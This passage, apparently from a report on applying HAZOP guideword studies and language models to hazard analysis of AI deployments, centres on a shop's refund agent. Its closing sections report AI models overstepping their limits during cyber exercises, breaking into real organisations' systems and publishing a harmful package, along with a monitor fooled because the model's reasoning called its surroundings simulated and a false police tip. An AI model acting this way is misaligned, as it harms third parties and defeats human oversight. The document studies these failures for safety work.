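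The clinic study also supports asking a separate group to make its own list. The SWIFT workshop took ten person-hours and added about 38 risks to the FMEA group's 72. At the refund shop, five other people could hold a two-hour SWIFT workshop, which would also take ten person-hours, about a quarter of the main team's meeting time. They should finish their list before seeing the main team's worksheet, because otherwise they may follow its ideas.

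## Whether language models can supply the missing expertise

A shop without a facilitator or a language-model specialist could instead ask a language model to propose deviations, causes and safeguards for each pairing of guideword and parameter. This would cost very little. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write HAZOP worksheets in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, and the cheapest cost about one US cent per worksheet. But the shop also needs to know how many of the rows are right, and whether its staff would recognise the wrong ones.

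### Models working alone

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and prompt, with no further help. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at least 21 on average were invalid.

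A model can write a row that resembles an expert's but is wrong. For the refund agent, it might write that a £20 refund is late because a manager was slow to approve it. This resembles the row about the 14-day limit, but nobody at this shop approves £20 refunds. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards. At the shop, a model might suggest reminding staff to look for duplicate refunds, whereas an engineer would check that the label on each request reaches the payment provider.

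In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried more careful prompting to analyse a portable drinking-water plant. They split the task into steps, supplied worked examples and had the model set out its reasoning. Experts on the plant then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the method as support for the early stages of a HAZOP, but still advise caution.

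Systems methods seem to be harder for models working alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM by themselves. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format better, but neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. That is a serious fault in STPA, where each stage builds on the one before. Sujan was more optimistic after a study with Slater and Crumpton, *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, in which analysts questioned the same two chatbots interactively about examples from healthcare and aviation. The analysts may have made the difference, so a team without them may not get the same results.

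These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two versions each of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. They collected 3,000 cases from real car projects and used 1,000 in the test. In every case, a car produces unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic vary. The model first describes what could happen and who could be hurt, then rates how common the situation is, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. A table in the car industry's safety standard converts these ratings into a safety class.

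Most of the models were very good at naming the people at risk. They did much worse at reproducing the chain of events the experts had described, where the best score was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models usually write plausible accounts of hazards, which is true but generous. In one of their examples, the experts describe a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model mentions a straight road and no distance. (The scenario printed with that example doesn't mention a slope either, so the model may have lost marks for something it was never told.)

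The models did even worse at assigning safety classes. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A short set of fixed rules scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models also put 14.9 per cent of the cases that needed a safety class into the category for cases that need none. This rose to 41 per cent when they were prompted to write out their reasoning first. The refund shop has no such classes, but it still has to judge that an electric shock matters more than a late refund. These results are a reason not to leave that judgement to a model.

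OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. A coding agent with access to the shop's software, rather than just a diagram, could probably check whether the label reaches the payment provider, which would partly make up for a missing engineer. Someone would still have to tell it how the returns desk works in January.

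### Automating part of STPA

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that language models and developers share the work. The proposal is meant for ordinary software products with machine-learning components, whose developers rarely have safety training. A model writes the long lists that STPA calls for, and the developers make the decisions. The paper's example is an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends walking trails.

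GPT-4o suggested which groups of people might have a stake in the assistant, what they valued and what they could lose. This produced a list of 20 groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people deciding how finely to divide them. It also proposed 10 to 15 remedies for each merged hazard. Under the proposal, developers choose which groups to analyse, judge which hazards are relevant and severe, and decide which remedies to adopt.

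The most useful finding came from analysing one of the remedies, a dashboard that Hong and colleagues had added for monitoring the assistant. When they worked through the ways a control action can go wrong, they realised that nobody had the job of checking the dashboard regularly, and that an operator might start to ignore its alerts. The refund shop left a similar gap around its supervisor.

The example also shows why people must set the priorities. One of the 50 hazards is that the assistant recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This combines damage to nature with danger to walkers, which need different remedies. Hong and colleagues then worked on poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent instead. That is harmless in an illustration, but a real team that made the same choice would have passed over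 the hazard most likely to kill someone.

Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis. They did not compare their process with analysis by people working unaided.

### Wrong rows that sound right

Experts can correct a poor draft. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in an earlier test of ChatGPT on STPA, about half of the unsafe control actions it listed needed an expert's correction. A returns clerk could also correct some rows, such as the row on the manager's approval. But suppose the model writes that the payment provider blocks duplicate refunds, when it doesn't block duplicate partial refunds. A clerk would have no reason to doubt the claim, and the team would close the row.

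These tests measured the high rate of wrong entries, but none of them gave model-written hazard worksheets to untrained staff, so it is an inference that non-specialists would accept those entries. The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), in which 34 students looked for defects, such as ambiguities and contradictions, in written requirements for two video games. Each student checked one document with ChatGPT and the other without it.

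The students were about 8 per cent less accurate at detecting defects with ChatGPT, and they saved no time. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the true loss may be smaller or zero. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12 per cent between sessions, compared with 7 per cent for those who started with it. This is surprising, because the second group had just stopped using a tool that seemed to be lowering their accuracy. An organisation that wants its staff to get better at finding hazards might therefore have them analyse the first few nodes without a model. But the students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and wording faults are only a small part of what a HAZOP team looks for.

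Some developers try to make bad rows easier to spot. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built a tool with fixed checkpoints for engineers, because simply asking a model to "list hazards" often produces answers that are inconsistent and hard to trace to the information supplied. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a program that bases its aviation hazards on incident reports in a NASA database so that reviewers have evidence to check. The shop has no such database, but it could count a safeguard the model suggests only after someone has found it in the payment provider's documentation or tested it.

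### When a model assesses its relatives

The refund agent runs on a language model, and the shop may well use the same model to look for hazards. If the agent treats a message about an electric shock as routine, the model may also overlook that hazard during the assessment. The worksheet would then omit the cases the agent handles badly.

This risk probably varies by hazard. A model can describe forged notes accurately and still fall for one, because knowing about a trick and resisting it are different abilities. The risk is greatest where the agent would fail by not noticing something.

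Models from different companies can also share a weakness. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave 60 scenarios with sensor readings to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B. All five were nearly perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit. None gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high but each was just below its limit. A refund agent might face the same pattern with a new account, a third claim in a month and a slightly odd message, none of which is alarming alone. These are older models, and newer ones may not share the weakness, but the result suggests that using another company's model as the assessor does not guarantee that it will catch hazards the first model missed.

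Wu and colleagues tested for a related bias, whether a model favours answers from its own family. They had one Qwen model grade the written answers of two others, then repeated the grading with GPT-5.5. The two graders agreed with human experts about equally well, differing by no more than 0.027 on any measure of agreement, so the Qwen model did not noticeably favour the other Qwen models. But it was given the experts' answers to compare against, which a model looking for hazards before launch would not have.

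Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, used an STPA tool built on language models to analyse the tool itself. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, it recovered all eight principles that its designers thought should govern such tools, such as logging every request. A weaker pair of models recovered three, so stronger models evidently help. However, the tool's instructions already contained the principles, and a program counted them by searching for matching words, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can discover its own blind spots.

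No published test appears to have measured whether a model misses more hazards when it assesses its own deployment than when it assesses another model's. The idea that a model shares blind spots with a deployment of itself is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Who should go first

A model's list can also do harm even when every row is correct, because a team with a long list may check it instead of thinking for itself. At one minute per hazard, the refund team would need more than 19 hours to review 1,159 hazards, over twice as long as the whole guideword study. The team could avoid this by answering the questions itself first and then asking the model to look for gaps.

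*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 60 people who had to think of arguments for a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who thought first produced 5.6 ideas on average, against 3.9 for the others. If the order made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not firm. The ideas of those who thought first also overlapped less with the model's, which is partly inevitable because they wrote their first three before seeing any of its suggestions. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task, which might explain some of the extra ideas.

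A randomised trial in medicine points slightly the other way. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the model, doctors scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first did about 9 percentage points better than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

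But the model alone scored nearly 90 per cent in that trial, so doctors who followed it closely were relying on diagnoses that were better than their own. In Lee and colleagues' test, most of the models' scenarios were invalid, so a team that followed them closely would do worse.

Siddique uses a calculation to argue that people should go first in hazard analysis. Siddique assumes that an analyst working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and a model finds 65 per cent. For the case where the model drafts first, Siddique multiplies the analyst's 85 per cent by a factor for each of four effects: the analyst thinks within the model's categories (0.8), spends most of the effort on checking (0.3), gives up some discoveries that the model doesn't support (0.7) and gets less time from managers (0.6). This leaves the analyst about a 9 per cent chance of catching a hazard the model missed, so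 together they would find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68 per cent. Siddique's figure is 90 per cent when the analyst goes first and the model looks for gaps.

Siddique chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. Siddique also gives the analyst who goes first all of the usual time. If managers cut that analyst's time by 40 per cent too, the total would fall from 90 to about 67 per cent, and the advantage would disappear. With full time in both cases, going first would give a total of 90 per cent, compared with 70. So even on Siddique's assumptions, going first helps only if the company doesn't treat the model as a reason to shorten the meetings.

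No experiment appears to have tested whether a hazard analysis goes better when people list the hazards first or when the language model does. For a team of non-specialists, it is still better for people to go first, because the models' hazard lists have been unreliable and the team would find it hard to reject the bad entries.

However, the model shouldn't see the team's worksheet before it makes its own list. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it had seen them, and in 3 per cent when it had not. It copied them despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. The shop should therefore give the model only the description of the refund agent and the grid of questions. The facilitator can then use the model's extra rows as the checklist at the end of each node.

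## Where guideword studies fail and how AI affects those failures

Some gaps in a worksheet come from the HAZOP method itself or from the way companies use it, and have little to do with what the team or its language model knows. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists a dozen weaknesses, summarising a 2015 critique by the process safety consultant Paul Baybutt. They involve poorly chosen parameters, deviations that occur together, effects that spread from one part of a plant to another, and a lack of guidance on finding causes. Another is the "deceptive sense of security" that comes from how orderly a HAZOP looks. AI makes many of these problems worse, but chemical companies already have cheap remedies for several of them.

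### Parameters and rote questions

HAZOP teams often choose parameters from a short checklist and probably miss hazards as a result, as Baybutt argued in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies* (2014). Some teams start from a ready-made list of deviations, such as "no flow" and "high temperature", without working out what the node should do. Primatech's *HAZOP Practices to Avoid* recommends first writing the design intent, including who works with the node and what surrounds it, then taking the parameters from that intent and applying the guidewords to them.

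A single pairing can take some thought to interpret. Primatech's *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018) gives the example "as well as flow", which is unclear until somebody asks what else could happen while a liquid flows. One answer is that the liquid polymerises and blocks the pipe. At the refund shop, "as well as a confirmation message" is equally unclear until somebody asks what else the message might contain. If a customer returns a gift, the agent might reveal the address of the person who sent it. The payment node's four parameters all describe the money, so they would not lead the team to this hazard.

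Chemical engineers have decades of experience with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. A company deploying AI has no comparable list of parameters and may use whatever it already measures, such as accuracy and response time. A language model also makes it easier to do the study by rote, because it can fill every cell of the worksheet in minutes. Managers may then trust the worksheet because it is full. The best protection is for people to write the design intent before they look at any list.

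### Causes and combinations

Guidewords help a team think of a deviation, but not of what could cause it. An engineer can list the things that stop a pump, but nobody can do the same for why a language model misreads a message, so the team may write "model error" in the cause column, which gives them nothing to act on. A list of common causes helped Taylor's team at the distillation unit, and the shop could compile one from past AI incidents. Many causes will still be unknown, and in those rows the team should prefer safeguards that work whatever the cause. The £100 limit blocks a £900 refund whether the agent misread the price, believed a forged note or confused two customers.

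A diagram can also omit the cause of a failure. Crawley describes a drain in a refrigeration plant with a non-return valve whose spring was so strong that the oil could not push it open. The symbol on the diagram did not show the type of valve, so a HAZOP team could not have seen the fault there. For critical equipment, Crawley recommends a separate FMEA that examines the extremes of its operating range. A box labelled "language model" leaves out much more than a valve symbol does, including the model's version, settings and instructions. The shop would need to test that component separately with unusual messages.

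Combined deviations are hard to examine because there are so many. The 2001 edition of IEC's standard suggests examining single deviations first and then using a fault tree to assess several together. The refund study had about 90 questions, which make about 4,000 possible pairs and would take about 330 hours at five minutes per pair. The team could limit itself to pairs that share a cause, or in which one deviation disables the safeguard against the other.

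AI probably makes such combinations more common. Two valves rarely stick at the same time unless something connects them, but in the refund agent a single model reads the message, chooses the rule, decides the amount and writes the note to staff. If an angry customer writes, "Fine, keep the money," one misreading could cause four deviations. The model might record that the customer has withdrawn the claim, apply the rule for withdrawn claims, refuse the refund and tell staff that the customer is satisfied.

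### Effects that travel between nodes

A deviation in one node may cause harm in another. IEC advises teams to carry the implications forward, but admits that in practice they frequently don't. *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (Turner, 2019) describes one remedy, called "scope stitching". While the team examines one node, it also considers how faults in that node would affect the next one, and vice versa. It does the same from the other side when it reaches the next node, so it reviews every boundary twice. This would give the refund team two chances to notice that a lost reply from the payment provider could lead staff to pay again.

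Scope stitching works less well when an effect skips several nodes, which can easily happen with text. A forged approval that arrives at message intake may reappear in the agent's note to staff, who might assume the agent had checked it. The team should therefore also follow at least one deceptive message through all six nodes.

### Start-up, outages and updates

ICI developed HAZOP for large plants in steady operation. According to Crawley, when the offshore oil industry adopted the method, its teams also mostly studied the steady state. The Process Improvement Institute says 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The consultancy gives no data for this, and it sells hazard studies of these modes. Even a much lower figure would be concerning, because most continuous plants spend little time in them. If a plant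 spent 5 per cent of its hours in non-routine operation and had 75 per cent of its accidents then, its hourly accident rate would be about 57 times as high as in normal operation.

AI deployments have similar modes.

| Chemical plant | AI deployment | What could go wrong at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | A new version of the model | The new version pays in doubtful cases that the old one passed to staff |
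| Emergency shutdown | The shop suspends the agent | Approved refunds remain unpaid and nobody tells the customers |
| Operation with part of the plant shut down | A backup model takes over during an outage | The backup's instructions omit the rule about electric shocks |
| Maintenance | Staff edit the policy or the agent's permissions | Somebody raises the £100 limit for a test and forgets to restore it |
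| Trial runs | A test environment | A test agent connected to the real payment system pays real money |

Backup models deserve particular attention because, in one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, every successful attack involved requests diverted to an older model.

Crawley also wants teams to identify a "safe holding position", a stable state operators can fall back to when something goes wrong. The refund agent, for example, could keep accepting requests and recording their dates without paying any refunds. This is safe only for a while, because the 14-day legal limit still applies. The team would have to decide how many days to wait before staff start paying refunds by hand.

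This failure is one of the easiest to fix. The team can study each mode separately, using the steps of the procedure as nodes. The Process Improvement Institute normally needs only two guidewords for such procedures, so the team would ask 16 questions about an eight-step update procedure. At five minutes each, these would take 80 minutes.

### No full specification for a general-purpose model

A more fundamental objection to using HAZOP for AI is that a team can't apply the guidewords unless it can say what the system should do, which HAZOP calls the design intent. IEC says a study's value depends on a complete and accurate design intent, and observes that most written intents cover only normal operation. Primatech finds no universal standard for what the design intent of a chemical process should include. The intent of a language model is much harder to specify than that of a chemical process,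 because people can ask the model for almost anything.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes doubts that a longer specification would solve the problem. He is responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged researchers to write hundreds of pages describing the behaviour and acceptable errors of AI in different applications. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a solar probe.

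According to Byrnes, engineers making a device that has to work the first time know exactly what it should do in every situation they care about, and what heat, vibration or hostile interference it will face. They also understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They test whether the device passes, but also collect many measurements during the tests. If the measurements differ from the predictions, the engineers have overlooked something.

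Byrnes then imagines applying this approach to AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a highly capable person. The AGI's owner wants it to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a quantity every few milliseconds within a certain error. But when Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because that kind didn't exist yet. An AGI entrepreneur would be valuable because it could do things its owner hadn't thought of.

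Byrnes still calls these engineering practices the bare minimum for AGI, because people may get no second chance once AGIs can spread around the world and entrench their power. A specification might have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes admits to not knowing what that would look like.

Byrnes rejects the reply that developers need only specify what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that an AGI that obeys the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, he argues, 300 pages of prohibitions are no better than the single instruction "Don't do bad things." This second point does not fully hold for ordinary deployments, because a specification also supplies facts. Even a well-meaning refund agent could not guess that the shop allows £15 for a scratched lamp.

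Developers might instead test each slightly more capable system before building the next. Byrnes objects that the test conditions would still differ from the ones that matter. For example, testing a nuclear bomb at a tenth of the power would not settle whether the full-power bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

In the comments on the essay, one reader proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail completely at high speed in cold rain. The refund shop faces a mild version of this problem, because real customers will write messages unlike any in its tests.

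### Limiting the use instead of the model

A deployment can have a limited purpose even when its model does not. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities similarly assess particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf considers the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" without such limits because they have too many applications.

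Khlaaf describes the operating conditions under five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including users, staff and those whose data the system uses
- the routes by which harm or an attack can travel, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as disability, race and language
- the assets at stake, such as money, data and equipment

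Assessors work through these headings and consider how they interact. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer detection program was trained on data that do not properly represent some groups, so it may miss a cancer on darker skin.

This approach works fairly well for the refund agent, which handles refunds for household goods. The team can give the payment node exact limits on amount, date and destination. The heading for protected characteristics also reveals a gap in the worksheet, since the team never considered whether the agent refuses customers more often when they write poor English. The shop could measure this by sending the same requests in fluent and broken English.

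But the shop can enforce its limits on what the agent pays much more easily than its limits on what customers write. Software can reject a refund of £101, but it cannot stop a customer from mentioning an electric shock in a complaint about delivery. The agent has to recognise from the text that such a case is outside its domain, and it may misread that too. Khlaaf's proposal therefore gives the team a firm intent for payments and a looser one for messages. That is enough for a useful study if the shop tests how often the agent fails to hand over unusual cases.

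The proposal works less well for an open-ended assistant. Suppose the shop gives its office staff an assistant that can read their email and files, browse the web and write programs. The intent "help employees with their work" has no measurable quantity to which MORE and LESS could apply. If the staff had 20 uses for the assistant and each took two days of meetings to assess, like the shorter refund study, the assessments would take 40 days, and the staff would probably find new uses during that time.

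The team could study the assistant's permissions instead. One intent might be "Send an email outside the company only after an employee has approved its text and recipient." BEFORE then means sending the email without waiting for approval, and OTHER THAN means sending text that differs from what was approved. Studying permissions would cover many of the assistant's actions, but not a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that an employee later uses to set prices.

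Permissions can also have the loopholes that Byrnes describes. An assistant forbidden to email customer records might paste them into a web form. Another reader of the essay suggested specifying the unwanted outcomes, as STPA does. The outcome "customer records leave the company" covers both routes, though the team would still have to think of each route to block it.

A limited intent makes HAZOP workable for a narrow tool and partly workable for an assistant. It helps little with Byrnes's AGI entrepreneur, which would need very broad permissions to be useful.

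### When the intent itself causes harm

Even with a perfect specification, HAZOP can miss harm that a system does while meeting its intent, because the guidewords prompt analysts to look for departures from that intent. Khlaaf complains that AI developers often equate safety with a system meeting its intent, whereas safety engineers also consider this kind of harm. The £25 refund for the dangerous kettle was the correct payment, so the guidewords would reveal no deviation at the payment node.

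This problem is no worse for AI than for other systems, and a small change in procedure would help. Before applying guidewords to a node, the team could ask who might be hurt if the node worked perfectly. For the refund agent, six such questions at five minutes each would take half an hour.

### Hostile users

A HAZOP team often drops a deviation because it is unlikely, as the team in the fuel example did with the blocked filter. That reasoning fails when somebody wants the deviation to happen, because a dishonest customer can cause it on purpose and keep trying until it works. IEC asks designers to identify reasonable misuse, but a determined attacker will go further. Language models make the problem worse because an attack may require only typing.

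Khlaaf explains that safety and security specialists approach this differently because safety analysis protects people and their surroundings from the system, while security analysis protects the system from hostile surroundings. Khlaaf would still include attacks in a wider safety assessment as one type of hazard. A guideword team can do this by asking who would gain from each deviation. If anyone would, the team should not close the row merely because the deviation seems unlikely. The team will still need testers to find out which forged notes work.

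### Actions that nobody carries out

According to Crawley, some companies treat a HAZOP as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions it recommends. This creates legal as well as practical risk, because lawyers may obtain the list of actions after an accident. Feltoe recommends requiring a senior manager to sign the final report before start-up, confirming that the company has completed every action or formally accepted an exception.

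Staff may also never see the results. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that plant operators usually know little about their own plant's HAZOP and sometimes cannot access it. At the shop, the staff who receive cases from the agent should at least have the hand-over rows, so that they know to check the payment record before paying again. AI makes little difference to either problem, and the same remedies should work.

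### Change after launch

Feltoe warns that if a company changes a design without proper control after the study, the HAZOP of the changed parts becomes meaningless. The IEC says the best time for a study is just before the design is frozen. It also recommends periodic reviews to catch "creeping change", a series of small alterations that add up. Pasman and Rogers put the usual interval between HAZOPs at about five years.

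An AI deployment may never have a frozen design, because the shop edits its policy, the supplier updates the model, and customers learn from each other what the agent will accept. If the supplier updated the model monthly, a worksheet left unrevised for five years would be 60 versions out of date.

The shop could not repeat the whole study every month, but it could record in each row what that row depends on, such as the model version, a page of the policy or a piece of payment software. When one of these changes, the team would reread the affected rows and repeat their tests. A new model version would affect many rows, and a new delivery charge only a few.

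This method misses changes that nobody announces. Chambers warns that both periodic reassessment and reassessment after a particular trigger can miss risks that vary over time, and recommends continuous oversight. The shop could count refunds each week by amount and reason, and investigate any sudden increase. Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses, because these can reveal scenarios that the HAZOP team overlooked. At the shop, every attempted refund that the £100 limit blocks is a near miss. Monitoring still detects many problems only after they have begun, so none of these measures fully protects against changes after launch.

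### Safeguards that fail together

A worksheet may list several safeguards against the same deviation, but they protect less than they seem to if one problem can disable them all. Leveson gives the example of the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which released poisonous gas in 1984. Flawed design, inadequate maintenance and economic pressure had undermined its many layers of protection, including the refrigeration system, which was switched off.

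Chambers's analysis of the self-driving factory vehicle shows how much this can matter. Chambers assumes that a navigation error could lead to a collision once every ten years if nothing intervened, and assigns each safeguard an assumed probability of failing when needed.

| Safeguard | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Software that detects abnormal behaviour | 1 in 10 |
| A remote operator who can take over | 1 in 10 |
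| A separate laser-based system that avoids collisions | 1 in 100 |
| An emergency stop button | 1 in 10 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the expected collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year, or one collision in a million years. That is ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years.

But if the detection software shares the navigation software's training data, it may not count as a separate safeguard. Without counting it, the rate rises to one collision in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. Chambers treats the stop button as independent because it does not rely on AI, but a person still has to press it. If that person is also the remote operator, fatigue could make them fail at both tasks. Leaving out all three safeguards gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one collision in 1,000 years, which is 100 times worse than the target. The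 probabilities are illustrative, but much of the apparent safety comes from assuming that the safeguards are independent.

Companies that deploy AI may be especially prone to this failure because adding another model is an easy way to add a safeguard. The shop might use a second model to check refunds and a third to monitor conversations. One forged note might get past all three, particularly if they belong to the same model family.

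The shop can measure part of this risk by giving the checking model only the forged notes that have already deceived the agent. If it catches 95 per cent of all forged notes but only 40 per cent of these, the shop should assume the lower rate. Safeguards of a different kind, such as fixed software limits, are less likely to fail for the same reason as a model. Feltoe advises design engineers to identify hazards as if the safeguards had failed, and only then assess the safeguards. The team could also list what would disable each safeguard and look for causes that appear more than once.

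### What a change of procedure can repair

How AI affects a failure is a separate question from whether the company can repair it. The judgements in this table are mostly inferences, because no study appears to have measured how often these failures occur in HAZOPs of AI deployments.

| Failure | Effect of AI | Can a change of procedure repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen parameters | Worse | Mostly, if the team writes the design intent first |
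| Rote questions | Worse if a model fills in the grid | Yes, if people answer first |
| Little guidance on causes | Worse | Partly, with lists of causes and safeguards that work whatever the cause |
| Combined deviations | Worse | Partly, by examining selected pairs |
| Effects that travel between nodes | Worse | Mostly, by reviewing each boundary twice and following a message through |
| Neglected modes of operation | Unchanged | Yes, with a separate study of each mode |
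| No full specification | Worse | Mostly for a narrow tool, partly for an open-ended assistant |
| Harm from the intended behaviour | Unchanged | Mostly, with an extra question for each node |
| Hostile users | Worse | Partly, but the company also needs testing |
| Neglected follow-up | Unchanged | Yes, with a manager's sign-off before launch |
| Change after launch | Worse | Partly, with linked rows, repeated tests and monitoring |
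| Safeguards that fail together | Worse | Partly, with different kinds of safeguard and tests of shared failures |

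## Comparing and combining guideword studies with red teaming

A company that repairs its guideword study in all these ways will still have to test the running system. A comparison that counted what a HAZOP team and a red team each found in the same AI deployment would help the company divide its time between the two methods. No such comparison appears to have been published, so the best substitute is to consider whether either method would have prevented past incidents.

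Fitting guidewords to past incidents is a weak test, because anyone who knows what happened can find a guideword that fits. Eleven guidewords applied to enough parameters will describe nearly any event. Tirupathi and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of hindsight when they tested LITMUS, their program for identifying which risks apply to a planned use of AI. They took 200 real incidents, removed the names and used a language model to rewrite each one as a plan for a system that had not yet gone wrong. LITMUS classified the recorded type of risk as relevant in 196 cases.

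However, LITMUS also found a risk in 33 of 120 invented cases that were meant to have none. It searched the live web for evidence, so it may have seen reports of the original incidents. One of its four misses was a case based on Zillow, which closed its house-buying business after its system predicted house prices inaccurately. LITMUS found research describing accurate price models and concluded that the risk did not apply. A HAZOP team could make the same mistake by dismissing a deviation because the technology usually works.

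Even a correct answer at this level may achieve little. If someone had warned Zillow of "insufficient capability", the company still would not have known what to change. It is fairer to judge the following cases by whether a team would have written down a specific action and whether anyone would have carried it out.

### Tests with an open door

In 2026, Anthropic gave several Claude models exercises, built by an outside company called Irregular, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, the models broke into the systems of real organisations. One model attacked a company that had the same name as the invented target, and another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed.

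A guideword team would need a node for the network connection, with the intent "The model can reach the machines in the exercise and nothing else." Applying the guideword AS WELL AS to this intent gives the deviation "The model can also reach the internet." A competent team would almost certainly have considered this possibility.

The team might well have dismissed it, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it. The report also concedes that an exercise with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. The team could easily have entered "no internet access" as a safeguard and moved on, particularly if nobody from Irregular was in the room. A good facilitator would have asked who had checked. Checking means trying to open an outside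 web page from inside the exercise before each run, which takes about a minute. The odds that the team would have insisted on this check are closer to even.

Red teamers who attacked the test environment would have found the open connection almost immediately. But Anthropic had audited the models before release and found no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Its testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its limits.

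After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful package, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent. At a rate of 80 per cent, the chance of three runs all missing the problem is less than 1 per cent (0.2³ = 0.008), so a very small test would have been enough if somebody had thought of the scenario. Applying the guideword NO to the target suggests that scenario, since the model then has no machine it is allowed to attack. In at least two of the incidents, the model had failed to reach its intended target. But Anthropic designed the new exercise knowing what had happened, and a simulation may not reproduce how the models behave on the real internet.

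Testing also exposed a faulty safeguard that a worksheet would probably have listed as sound. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads records of a model's work afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

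The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident without any misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Applying AS WELL AS to the internet connection reveals no deviation, because the access was intended. To find the hazard, the team would have had to apply guidewords to what the model did online, or ask who might be hurt if the connection worked as intended.

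### A form that somebody reads

In July 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the police form and indicated it might have information about the case. The police later found the message marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it for investigation.

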